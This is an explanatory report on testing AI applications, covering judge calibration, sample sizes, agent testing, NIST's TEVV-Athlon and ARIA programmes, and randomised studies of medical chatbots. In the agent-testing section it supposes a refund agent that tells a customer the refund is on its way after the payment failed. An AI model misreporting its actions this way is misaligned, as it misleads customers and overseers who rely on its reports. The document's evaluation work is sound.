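A model judge is an AI system that can also fail. IMDA notes that judges may give different verdicts on the same output and may prefer longer answers. In a guest article for the pilot's report, Leigh Bates of the consulting firm PwC adds that a judge may be biased if it comes from the same model family as the application, though PwC had not observed this in its own assessments.

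To find out whether a judge is good enough, the team compares its verdicts with those of experts who have already settled their criteria. Shahul E.S., a co-founder of the evaluation company Ragas, recommends in another of the guest articles measuring only one to three qualities, and using a simple pass or fail where the boundary is clear. He also wants reviewers to give a reason for each verdict, because "fail" alone doesn't help anybody improve the judge. A hospital could proceed as follows:

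1. Experts mark a sample of outputs and write down their reasons, without seeing the judge's verdicts.
2. The team uses part of the sample to write and improve the judge's instructions.
3. It runs the judge on the rest of the sample, which nobody has used to write the instructions.
4. It counts missed failures and false alarms separately, and reads the cases where the judge and the experts disagree.
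5. It repeats the comparison when the judge's model or instructions change, and now and then on recent outputs.

Counting the two kinds of error separately matters because overall agreement can be misleading when failures are rare. In this invented example, experts and a judge marked the same 200 summaries for misleading wording.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts pass | 171 | 9 | 180 |
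| Experts fail | 8 | 12 | 20 |

The judge's verdicts match the experts' on 183 of the 200 summaries (91.5%), but the judge misses 8 of the 20 bad ones (40%). A judge that passed every summary would match the experts on 90% of them and find no failures.

The team can use these error rates to correct later results. Suppose the judge fails 80 of 1,000 new summaries. It catches 60% of bad summaries and wrongly fails 5% of good ones, so if *x* is the true share of bad summaries, 0.60*x* + 0.05(1 − *x*) = 0.08. The estimated share of bad summaries is therefore about 5.5%, compared with the 8% that the judge failed. This correction is rough because the 60% comes from only 20 bad summaries, so the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 81%.

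The hospital could narrow that range by adding more bad summaries to the sample, including some that a tester has deliberately damaged. The share of bad summaries would then be unrealistic, but this doesn't matter for measuring how many of them the judge catches. Artificial errors may be easier to spot than real ones, so the sample should contain as many real errors as possible.

A judge can't be much more trustworthy than the marks it is calibrated against. If two gastroenterologists often disagree about what counts as misleading, a judge that matches one of them will often seem wrong to the other. In the colonoscopy application, a judge that misses 40% of bad wording might still help pick out summaries for a person to read, but it would be a poor choice for approving summaries that no person will check.

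### Setting the pass mark

There is no universal pass mark, because the same error rate can be harmless in one use and dangerous in another. The Singapore AI Safety Institute suggests two ways to set one. For some failures, the team tolerates no cases. If one appears in a test, the team has to fix the cause and retest until the failure no longer appears, however good the overall score is. For the other failures, the team can compare the system with an earlier version, with people who do the same work, or with similar systems.

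At the hospital, mixing up two patients' reports is an obvious candidate for zero tolerance. A wrong interval is harder to classify because doctors sometimes recommend wrong intervals too. If the hospital insisted on perfection, it might reject an application that makes fewer mistakes than its staff. Comparing the application with doctors seems fairer, as long as both work from the same reports and the same experts mark the results without knowing which came from the application. The hospital could still refuse to tolerate the worst errors, such as a ten-year interval for a patient who should return in one year.

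A test that sets a pass mark for errors usually needs another for usefulness. An application that referred every report to a doctor would never recommend a wrong interval, but it would save nobody any work. The hospital might therefore also require the application to handle, say, 85% of reports without referring them to a doctor.

Teams should choose their pass marks before they see the results. Otherwise they may decide that 94% is enough because the application scored 94%. If the hospital rewrites its instructions until all the failed reports pass, it has shown only that the application can handle those reports. The Changi testers suspected that the instructions might have fitted some of their examples too closely, though they had not investigated this. Testing on new reports gives a better idea of whether a fix works.

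### How many cases a test needs

A test that finds no failures may simply have been too small. Suppose a failure affects a share *p* of all cases. One case chosen at random avoids it with a probability of 1 − *p*, and *n* independent cases all avoid it with a probability of (1 − *p*)^*n*. To have a probability *c* of seeing the failure at least once, the tester needs (1 − *p*)^*n* to be no larger than 1 − *c*. Solving for *n* gives:

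*n* = ln(1 − *c*) / ln(1 − *p*)

The table gives the results, rounded up.

| Share of cases with the failure | Cases for a 95% chance of seeing it | Cases for a 99% chance | Cases for a 99.99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 | 180 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 917 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 9,206 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 | 92,099 |

In a guest article for the pilot's report, Safeer Mohiuddin of Guardrails AI writes that testers need about 10,000 prompts per risk category to be 99.99% confident of catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time. IMDA repeats the figure in a footnote to the Starter Kit, but the correct number is roughly 92,000. With 10,000 prompts, the probability of seeing the failure at least once is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%.

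The mistake may come from the average: a failure with a rate of 1 in 10,000 occurs once in 10,000 prompts on average, but there is still a 37% chance that it won't occur at all. The correct figure strengthens Mohiuddin's main argument that testers can't find very rare failures just by running huge numbers of prompts.

By the same reasoning, if *n* independent cases produce no failures, testers can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*, because ln(0.05) is about −3. The hospital's real results are confidential, but suppose it had tested 100 reports and found no wrong intervals. The true rate could still be as high as 3%, which would mean 30 patients a month with the wrong date at the illustrative volume of 1,000 reports a month. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, the hospital would need about 3,000 reports without a failure.

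IMDA's Starter Kit suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, while stressing that there is no magic number. If 50 prompts produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is still 6%, and with 200 it is 1.5%. Tests of this size can expose common failures early, but they can't show that a dangerous failure is rare, so "none" in a test plan means only that the testers saw none.

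The formulas also depend on three assumptions, and real tests often break them:

- The cases are independent. A thousand rewordings of one question are closer to one case than to a thousand, and so are many reports that follow the same template.
- The cases represent real use. Reports from Changi can't set a limit on the error rate at another hospital.
- The grader notices every failure. If it catches only 60% of them, the limit rises from 3/*n* to 5/*n*.

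Running the same report several times shows whether the application's answers are stable, but it doesn't add new situations. If a summary is wrong in one run out of five, a single run has an 80% chance of missing the problem. IMDA recommends looking at the average, best and worst results across runs.

Small samples make comparisons uncertain too. If the old version of an application makes five errors in 100 reports and the new one makes three, the difference could easily be due to chance. Testing both versions on the same reports helps because the team can look at where the answers differ.

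A hazard analysis can reduce the number of test cases a team needs by suggesting where to look. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1% of reports contain the abbreviation "TVA" and the model misreads it in half of them. The failure affects 0.5% of all reports, so a random sample needs 598 reports for a 95% chance of including at least one failure. If the testers collect only reports with "TVA", they need five. They can estimate the overall failure rate by multiplying the share of these reports that the model misreads by the share of all reports that contain the abbreviation. Targeted sampling works only for failures that somebody has thought of, so the team still needs a random sample to look for others.

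### What testing agents adds

When an agent can take actions, testers have to check what it did as well as what it wrote. The pilot offers limited evidence on this, since only three of its 17 applications used a language model to direct an agent's work. One was an online fact-checker that works in several steps. The testing firm Advai attacked it, and knowing what each step passed to the next helped the testers refine their attacks.

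The Singapore AI Safety Institute recommends a test environment that closely copies the real one, including the agent's tools, memory and filters, but is separate from live systems. For the customer-service agent that pays refunds, this could mean a copy of the payment system that records payments without moving any money. The copy should also sometimes return errors or stop working, as real tools do. If it records a payment but returns an error, testers can see whether the agent pays the customer twice.

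Testers can then measure the outcome, the steps and the agent's account of what happened. For a refund, the outcome is correct if the right customer received the right amount once. The steps are correct if the agent checked the customer's identity before it paid. The account is correct if the agent's final message matches the payment record. If the payment fails and the agent still tells the customer "your refund is on its way", its account is wrong, but a test that checks only the message would pass it.

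How strictly to check the steps depends on the task. If the workflow is fixed, testers can require the exact sequence. More open tasks often have several good solutions, so the institute prefers to check milestones, such as whether the right file has changed. The refund agent needs a mixture because it must always check identity before paying, but it probably doesn't matter whether it reads the order or the refund policy first.

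The institute also suggests giving partial credit for tasks an agent doesn't finish. This helps developers see where the agent gets stuck, but it can mislead a deployer. An agent that pays a refund and then fails to record it would get more credit than one that stopped at the start, even though it would do more damage by leaving the company open to paying again.

Agents that gather information can be tested on whether their sources support what they write. NIST has published checks for this, each with its own rubric. "Faithfulness" measures whether the source supports the claim, "completeness" whether the text captures the source's full message, and "sufficiency" whether the source is strong enough for the claim. Suppose a policy allows refund requests within 90 days, but only before travel. An agent that mentions only the 90 days gives a faithful but incomplete answer. If it relies on a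 customer's forum post for the rule, the evidence is insufficient even if the post is right.

Repeated runs matter more for agents, because a small chance of error at each step adds up. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) asks NIST to have reliability evaluated separately from capability. An agent that completes a task in 90% of attempts may look very capable, but if the attempts are independent, it has only about a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. A company that uses an agent to handle thousands of refunds needs to know both figures.

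### NIST's draft framework for building a test programme

*The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST, 2026) is a draft method for combining such tests into one assessment. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. NIST published the draft in August, after its ARIA pilot tried several layers of testing on AI applications, and accepted comments until 6 October. The framework covers older statistical models as well as language models and agents.

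An organisation that follows the method produces a "TEVV-Athlon". Its "Events" and "Tools" generate data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. At the hospital, an Event might be a run on 300 labelled reports, a Tool might be the program that compares the facts, and a Block might cover the accuracy of the extracted facts. *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) names the four stages. The hospital's tasks in the table are illustrative.

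| Stage | At the hospital |
|---|---|
| Articulate and organise | Decide that the assessment must show whether clinicians can use summaries without checking each one against the reports |
| Define and construct | Choose the failures to measure, collect the reports, calibrate the judge and set the pass marks |
| Apply and measure | Run the tests on the whole application and its components |
| Synthesise and interrogate | Work out what the results mean for that decision, and what remains unknown |

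The draft has no standard list of tests that every system must pass. It also warns about Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure can stop being useful once people treat it as a target. If the hospital rewarded its developers for raising the average summary score, they could do so by improving the wording and the easy facts while the summaries still gave the wrong number of polyps. NIST recommends combining several kinds of evaluation, including tests in real conditions.

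Because organisations set their own objectives, they can choose ones that their systems already meet, and two hospitals that follow the method may get results that can't be compared. The draft illustrates the method with a constructed example, which can show how the parts fit together but not whether the method finds more failures than a simpler plan.

Marks, a consultant on technology risk, thinks managers should ask what the assessors wanted to learn, why they chose their measurements, which assumptions or limitations affected the results, and what they left untested. These questions also help when a vendor supplies the results. A hospital buying a summarising tool, for example, might find that the vendor had tested only neatly typed reports from one laboratory.

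## Testing with real users in the intended setting

Labelled reports and model judges can show whether a summary is correct, but testers have to watch people use the system to learn what a clinician or patient does after reading it. Field testing, which NIST treats as a separate level of evaluation, is the most realistic way to do this. Experiments with volunteers are less realistic but cheaper, and they can reveal failures before any patient is at risk.

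### A randomised study of medical chatbots

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., 2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about a health problem. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a bleed around the brain. They revised each one until they all agreed which of five options, from self-care to an ambulance, was right. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions each scenario might involve.

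Bean and colleagues then recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used a language model (340 people had GPT-4o, 343 had Llama 3 and 314 had Command R+), and a control group of 301 could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went directly to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Participants played the patient in up to two scenarios, chose a course of action and named the conditions behind their choice. The conditions they named counted as a correct answer if at least one was on the doctors' list.

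The researchers also gave the models the full text of each scenario, with no participant involved. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7 | 99.2 | 90.8 |
| The model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7 | 67.0 | 73.2 |
| The participant names one in the final answer | Below 34.5 | Below 34.5 | Below 34.5 |
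| The model alone chooses the right course of action | 64.7 | 48.8 | 55.5 |
| The participant chooses the right course of action | Below 44.2 | Below 44.2 | Below 44.2 |

On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the people with chatbots, which implies that the control group succeeded in a little under half of cases. The groups did about equally well at choosing a course of action, and all of them tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

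The models themselves chose the wrong course of action almost half the time, so a participant who copied them would have done no better. The results for identifying conditions are better evidence that something went wrong in the interaction between the person and the chatbot. However, the scoring favours longer lists. Participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that listed five would have had more chances to match the doctors' list. This may explain part of the drop from 94.9% to below 34.5%, but it doesn't explain why the control group, scored the same way, did better than the people with chatbots.

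### Where the right answer got lost

Some of the loss happened during the conversation, because the models mentioned a relevant condition less often when they had to rely on what a participant told them. The rest happened afterwards, when participants left the relevant condition out of their answers.

Participants had trouble picking out the correct conditions from the chatbot's suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions participants listed in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition most often, but its users named the fewest relevant conditions on average. That difference between the groups of users could be due to chance. A tester who only searched the transcripts for correct conditions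 would have ranked Command R+ first.

The researchers also read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed. Seven of these participants mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked. Several participants asked narrow questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited what the model could usefully answer.

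The models made mistakes too. In two conversations, the model started with a correct answer and added wrong ones after the participant gave more details. In two others, it focused on a minor term, such as "Saudi Arabia". In one conversation, the model gave part of a US phone number and the Australian emergency number, neither of which would help someone in Britain. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

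These problems call for different remedies. A chatbot could make up for an incomplete first message by asking about symptoms, but it would still need to make clear which of its suggestions is most likely or most urgent. The colonoscopy application could have the same problems in a simpler form. If a clinician pastes in only one of the two reports, the software can require the other before continuing. If the summary is complete but the clinician reads only the last line, the hospital has to change the layout or the way people work.

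### Exam questions and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues checked whether tests without real users would have predicted these results. They took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, and compared each model's score on them with the scores of the participants who had used it. The model's exam score was higher than its users' score for naming conditions in all 30 combinations of model and scenario, and higher than their score for choosing a course of action in 26. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%.

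The exam scores were also largely uncorrelated with the participants' results, so they didn't indicate which scenarios people would find hard. However, some of those scores are unreliable because the benchmark had only six suitable questions on tinnitus and ten on the bleed around the brain. Such small samples would weaken the correlation even if exam questions were a fairly good guide to people's performance.

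For the other comparison, GPT-4o played the patient. It read the scenario, described the symptoms in simple language to one of the three models, and answered the same two questions as the participants. Over 300 conversations, the simulated patients chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. Their answers also varied much less than people's. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one.

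The researchers measured the relationship between simulated and human scores with regression slopes, not correlation coefficients. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated patients did 10 percentage points better on one scenario than on another, people did 10 points better too. A slope of 0 would mean the simulated scores did not help predict the human ones.

| Model | Slope for course of action | Slope for conditions |
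|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

The margins are wide because each slope is based on only ten scenarios, but even their upper ends are well below 1. This is a problem for testers who rely on simulation, as many did in the Singapore pilot. Simulated users can still be good at producing unusual questions, but ones as simple as these are a poor basis for estimating how many people will get the right answer. A newer simulator whose users forget symptoms and misread advice might come closer, but testers would have to compare it with real people to find out.

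### Newer systems and real symptoms

The participants were paid £2.25 each to act as patients, and had no pain or fear to make them careful. Real patients may try harder, but they may also panic or leave out something embarrassing. Real patients also have to notice their symptoms, whereas the participants could read theirs on the screen. The scenarios covered mostly common conditions, which the control group had a good chance of recognising. All three models were in use in 2024 and are far behind those of late 2026. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but thought it unclear whether people using them would do better.

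In *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), 13,917 Fitbit app users described their own symptoms to one of five versions of a Google chatbot. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most chatbots do. The other four drew out more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. When participants later reported a clinician's diagnosis, the researchers checked whether it was among the chatbot's top five. The four versions that drew out more information were about 28% more accurate on average than the user-led version.

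This fits the transcripts in which people left out symptoms, and suggests that a better interview can recover much of what they omit. But Breda and colleagues measured the chatbot's diagnoses, not what users believed or did afterwards, so the study doesn't show whether people can use a correct list of diagnoses. Only 1,228 participants reported a clinician's diagnosis, and those who never saw a clinician may have had different problems. The user-led version ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is also an old model now.

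Google also offered 5,960 US adults a tool that prepares people for a doctor's visit, as *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes. Users of the tool more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask than people who had a chatbot with minimal instructions. Clinicians rated the tool's conversations as more comprehensive than the chatbot's and about as safe. Participants answered the survey immediately after the conversation, so their answers can't show whether the visit went better.

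In another study, a Google chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients at one hospital while physicians watched every conversation. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), the physicians never had to stop a conversation for any of the preset safety reasons, though they corrected or added to as many as six. By the 3/*n* rule, the true rate of such stops could still be as high as about 3%. The study had no comparison group, and Google's parent company funded it.

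Watching people can also reveal questions that no exam would contain. In *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need*, Bali, Arakawa and colleagues (2026) asked 73 skin cancer patients to practise caring for a mock wound in 14 steps, while a researcher played a voice assistant. Of the 160 questions that needed an answer, 67 depended on information the written procedure couldn't supply, such as what the patient was holding ("Is this the tape?") or had already done.

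The researchers then put the recorded questions to seven language models. When they added the full procedure and a clinical handout to the prompt, the average error rate fell from 68% to 55%. However, having the procedure in the prompt made six of the seven models more likely to move on to a later step before the patient had finished the current one. Telling models to avoid these errors reduced them but did not eliminate them, and a repeat with six newer models had the same result. A language model graded most of the answers, so the exact percentages are less certain than the pattern.

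None of these studies repeats the experiment by Bean and colleagues with late-2026 models and measures people's final decisions. The review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* found that evidence on how people respond to chatbot advice rested largely on what they intended to do rather than on their observed behavior. Newer chatbots probably give better advice and ask better questions, but how much this improves users' decisions is still mostly unknown.

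### When the users are doctors

The colonoscopy application's users are clinicians, who know far more than the public but can also accept wrong advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions without help and then with a language model, giving 736 pairs of answers. Their accuracy improved overall. Physicians who were wrong at first switched to the right answer 64.3% of the time when the model was right, and those who were right at first resisted the model's wrong advice 64.6% of the time.

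When physicians judged that at least one cited source supported the model's answer, they adopted correct advice 77% of the time, compared with 34% without such support. But they resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time, compared with 92% without it. The physicians themselves decided which citations were supportive, and some may have approved of a source because they already liked the answer, so these figures do not prove that citations made them less likely to resist wrong advice.

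Showing the source text beside each fact, as testers at Changi hospital suggested, could make a wrong summary look as if it had been checked. The hospital could test this without risk to patients. It could take summaries of 100 old reports, put a known error into 20 of them, and have some clinicians review all 100 with the source text and others without it. If, for example, those with the source text catch 16 errors on average and the others catch 9, the display probably helps. Clinicians who know they are in a test may read more carefully than usual, so they would probably catch fewer errors in normal work.

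### Two earlier failures outside the laboratory

Google's eye-screening program looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. In laboratory tests, it caught more than 90% of diseased eyes (sensitivity) and cleared more than 90% of healthy ones (specificity). Beede and colleagues (2020) then studied its use at 11 clinics in Thailand. In the first six months, the program rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to grade, often because nurses had taken them in rooms that were not dark enough. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another site, even when the nurse thought their eyes looked healthy. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part because they feared the patients would have to make an unnecessary journey. Slow internet connections also caused delays.

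The accuracy figures had not revealed any of these problems because they measured how well the program graded usable images. The program did better in a larger Thai study by Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022), with more than 7,000 patients at nine sites. It detected 91% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 85% for the retina specialists who reviewed the images. So the program could be useful despite the problems in the clinics, but its success also depended on lighting, connections and referrals.

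The other case concerns a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a large US supplier of medical records software, sold the model to hospitals and had reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. The area under the curve is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Wong and colleagues (2021) checked the model against the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and got 0.63. At the alert level they examined, the model flagged 18% of all stays but still missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and only about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis.

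Epic revised the model in 2022 and began recommending that hospitals train it on their own records before using it. Wong and colleagues did not study how staff reacted to alerts, but their results suggest that nurses may start to ignore all alerts once they find that seven out of eight are false. A hospital can detect poor accuracy before that happens by running a model on its own patients without showing anyone the scores.

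### Two systems that helped

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI on AI Consult, a tool that used GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes during a visit. It showed a green, yellow or red signal and interrupted the clinician only for red. Korom and colleagues (2025) compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

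The tool worked less well at the start, when clinicians left more than a third of red warnings unresolved. After Penda trained and coached them and tracked how they used the tool, the share fell to about 20%. A test of GPT-4o alone could not have shown this, because the model stayed the same while clinicians' use of it changed. The study found no significant difference in how many patients reported feeling better, and the organisations that built the tool also ran the study, so the tool's effect on patients' health remains uncertain.

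A Chinese trial supports the idea that working with local people helps. Tao, Zhou, Ding and colleagues worked with local stakeholders to design PreA, a chatbot for patients moving from primary care to a specialist. Patients who used it rated communication at 3.99 on average, compared with 3.44 for those who didn't. Patients did about equally well using it alone or with a person's help. PreA also outperformed a version of the same model with extra training on local dialogues, which suggests that consulting local people before building a system can improve it in ways that training on their data does not.

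### Choosing a design

The hospital can choose between four main designs. The entries in the table are illustrative.

| Design | Cost | Ethical concern | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | A few days of an observer's time, plus analysis | Privacy, and an observer who sees a dangerous mistake but says nothing | After several sessions with no new kind of problem, or at once if a patient is in danger |
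| Silent trial | Connecting the application to live records, and expert review of its outputs | What to do when it spots a mistake by a doctor | At a planned number of reports, or early if it is clearly not good enough |
| Staged release | Extra checking by clinicians for weeks or months | Patients may receive wrong advice | Pause at a set number of errors, or after one very serious one |
| Randomised trial | Many patients, independent review and statistical work | One group may receive worse care | At the planned size, or early if one group is clearly suffering more harm |

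Observation is the best place to start because it can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure. An observer could note whether clinicians open the original reports, how long they spend on each summary and what they do when they disagree with it. Patients who use chatbots at home, where an observer can't go, can keep a diary instead. *More than Decision Support* (2026) asked participants to report each day's chatbot conversations, what they had discussed with a doctor, and how the two sets of advice differed. However, people may forget entries or leave out conversations they would rather not share.

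In a silent trial, the application processes every new report while clinicians work as usual and never see its summaries. Unlike a test on selected and prepared reports, the trial includes late laboratory results, unfamiliar abbreviations and missing pages. The trial cannot show whether clinicians would rely too much on the summaries. The hospital also needs a rule for disagreements, such as when a doctor sets a return date in ten years and the application recommends three. A specialist outside the trial could review all such cases within a week, while there is still time to change the appointment if the doctor was wrong.

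A staged release begins with a few clinicians who check every summary against both reports. If the results are good, the hospital adds more clinicians and then reduces the checking. The study with 98 patients resembles the first stage because physicians watched every conversation and could step in. Its results don't show how safe the chatbot would be without physician supervision, so each reduction in checking needs its own test.

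Only a randomised trial can show fairly reliably that the system caused an improvement. The team can assign access by patient, clinician or clinic. Assigning it by patient is simple, but a clinician who learns from the application may also change how they treat patients without access. Assigning it by clinic avoids this but requires more patients. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes a hospital in Sichuan that randomised access to a chatbot when patients booked appointments and linked chatbot use to their medical records. Researchers can therefore study what happens at the visit, such as whether patients ask for more tests, without relying on surveys.

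Testers can also have people answer first without help and then with it. *The diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration* used this design to compare the language model DeepSeek with a search engine, and enrolled 6,360 people, according to its registry entry. Comparing each person's two answers shows how many wrong decisions the chatbot corrects and how many right ones it makes wrong, which an average score would not show. However, people who have already committed to an answer may be less willing to change it.

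Randomised trials need many patients when failures are rare. Suppose Changi wants to know whether clinicians need to check the summaries. In the invented figures used earlier, 5 in 1,000 patients go home with the wrong date if clinicians don't check the summaries, and 1 in 1,000 if they do. The trial would need about 2,900 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. That is almost six months of reports. Expert review of both groups' reports could take more than 1,700 hours, based on the 30 hours of staff time that Changi spent on about 100 reports.

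About 15 patients in the unchecked group would also get a wrong date. The trial might still be acceptable if a specialist reviewed every recommendation within a month, in time to move the appointments. The same plan would be unacceptable for a sepsis warning, where a delay of hours can kill. A small hospital will often do better with a silent trial and a staged release.

### Setting the stopping rules

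As with pass marks, teams should write their stopping rules before seeing results. The hospital could stop the release at once if a summary combined two patients' reports. For wrong intervals, it might expect a rate of 0.5%, or one in the first 200 summaries, and decide to pause if it found four or more. The chance of pausing would be about 2% if the true rate were 0.5%, and about 85% if it were 3%. Checking the count every day over a long release would cause more false alarms, so a statistician should adjust the limit.

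A team also needs to keep testing even if the first results look good. Early results in a small group vary a lot, and clinicians may check more carefully in the first weeks than they will later. The doctors in the earlier example, who gradually stopped reading the original reports, would pass a two-week trial. To detect that change, the hospital would have to measure over several months how often they notice mistakes.

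A model may be out of date by the time a long trial ends. Bean and colleagues finished collecting data in October 2024, and *Nature Medicine* published the results in February 2026. In a statement from the Oxford Internet Institute, Adam Mahdi, the study's senior author, compares user testing to clinical trials of new medicines. The comparison is reasonable regarding the need for evidence, but unlike a medicine, which stays the same after its trial, a model may be replaced by its supplier several times a year.

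The hospital can use the same model version throughout the trial and save the inputs. When a new version arrives, it can replay those inputs, as Bali and colleagues did with their patients' questions, and look for answers that have become worse. A replay takes hours instead of months. It can't show how people would react to the new answers, so a version that changes what clinicians see or how much they trust it needs at least a short new round of testing with real users.

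## Comparing the results with general evaluations

Once a team has run its own tests and watched people use the system, it can compare its findings with those of general evaluations. This shows whether the extra work revealed anything that a public benchmark would have missed. The table lists four ways to make the comparison.

| What the team compares | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
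| The risk categories of both kinds of test | Which failures the general test has no means of finding | Whether the general test finds the failures it does cover |
| Different tests of the same system | Whether the choice of test changes the verdict | Which verdict is right |
| How two tests rank the same models | Whether a general test would lead to the same choice of model | How often the chosen model will fail in use |
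| Test results and later failures | Whether a test gives useful warning | Whether it would do so for another system |

### Overlap of risk categories

Comparing categories takes little effort because it requires only documents. For each failure mode on its list, the team needs to check whether the general test has a category for it, whether any test case could trigger it, and whether the graders would count it as a failure. For example, AILuminate has a category that could include a wrong colonoscopy interval, but under its rules, graders do not assess accuracy. A team that read only the category names would think the benchmark covered this failure.

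Benchmarks for AI agents have similar gaps. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) sorts 40 of them into ten categories of risk. Nine categories each have at least three benchmarks devoted mainly to them. The tenth, robustness, has none, although it includes actions based on invented facts and errors that grow over several steps. Seven benchmarks fall mainly in the memory category, but none tests whether an agent loses its safety instructions when it condenses a long conversation to save space, which can happen without any attacker.

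A missing category shows only that the general evaluation did not test for a failure. To find out whether the failure happens, somebody has to run a test, as the Bloomberg researchers did when they tried general guardrails on financial risks. The comparison is also useful because the general list may contain a risk the team forgot.

### Three kinds of test on the same applications

NIST's Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme applies several kinds of test to the same applications. *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters and colleagues, 2024) explains that a system can perform its task well and still cause harm, so evaluators need to measure performance and risk separately.

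*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot. Each of the pilot's three scenarios represented a wider risk. In TV Spoilers, applications had to discuss a series without revealing the plot, much as other systems have to protect confidential data. In Meal Planner, they had to respect people's diets, which represented risks of personalisation, such as harmful bias. In Pathfinder, they gave travel advice, which tested whether they would confidently state false information.

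Each application went through model testing (with a fixed set of prompts), red teaming and field testing. Seven annotators then judged 508 dialogues, and the red teamers and field testers filled in questionnaires. NIST combined the answers in its Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx), a scale from 0 to 10 on which higher scores mean greater risk.

NIST published example scores for three applications, one in each scenario. The scores measure how far an application falls short of the requirements of its intended use.

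| | Pathfinder | TV Spoilers | Meal Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

Each application got its highest score from a different kind of test. The fixed prompts alone would have made Pathfinder seem almost free of problems and Meal Planner rather risky, while observing ordinary users alone would have made the two seem much closer. NIST warns against comparing the columns because each one combines a different application with a different task, so Meal Planner's 6.30 does not make it the worst of the three.

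The model testing scores are also based on very few prompts: five for Pathfinder, three for TV Spoilers and eight for Meal Planner. Seven of the eight Meal Planner prompts are about how to make hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, and the other is about whether the ingredients should include cheese. Some make sense only as part of a conversation, such as one that begins "Actually, this is what I meant."

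*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall et al., 2025) suggests three explanations for the gap between Meal Planner's scores in model testing and field testing. Users may have missed problems that annotators noticed, the model may handle isolated automated prompts badly, or the prompts may not resemble real meal planning. The published scores can't show which explanation is right.

### How the scores are combined

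Greenberg and colleagues describe the calculation as a tree with individual answers at the bottom. NIST converts these answers to the 0–10 scale and summarises them for each question. It then combines the questions into one score for annotators and one for users, and averages the two to get the score for each kind of test. NIST uses the mean for most of these steps, but uses medians for field testers' answers. The overall score is the highest of the three test scores.

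Taking the highest score is sensible for risk, since a good result in one test shouldn't cancel out a bad result in another. But it means Meal Planner's overall score comes entirely from those eight prompts. Averaging its three test scores would give 4.16 instead of 6.30.

Using the median instead of the mean also affects the results. Field testers' answers about TV Spoilers produced scores of 5.00, 1.67, 5.00, 5.00 and 0 on five questions. Their median is 5.00, but their mean is 3.33. If NIST had used the mean at this step, the field testing score would have been 3.46 instead of 4.29. Red teaming, at 3.55, would then have given the highest score for both TV Spoilers and Pathfinder.

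The three kinds of test also asked annotators different questions, with only five common to all three. These five cover general functionality, response quality, broken guardrails, and two aspects of how useful and current the answers were. Averaging the published scores for just these five gives a fairer comparison.

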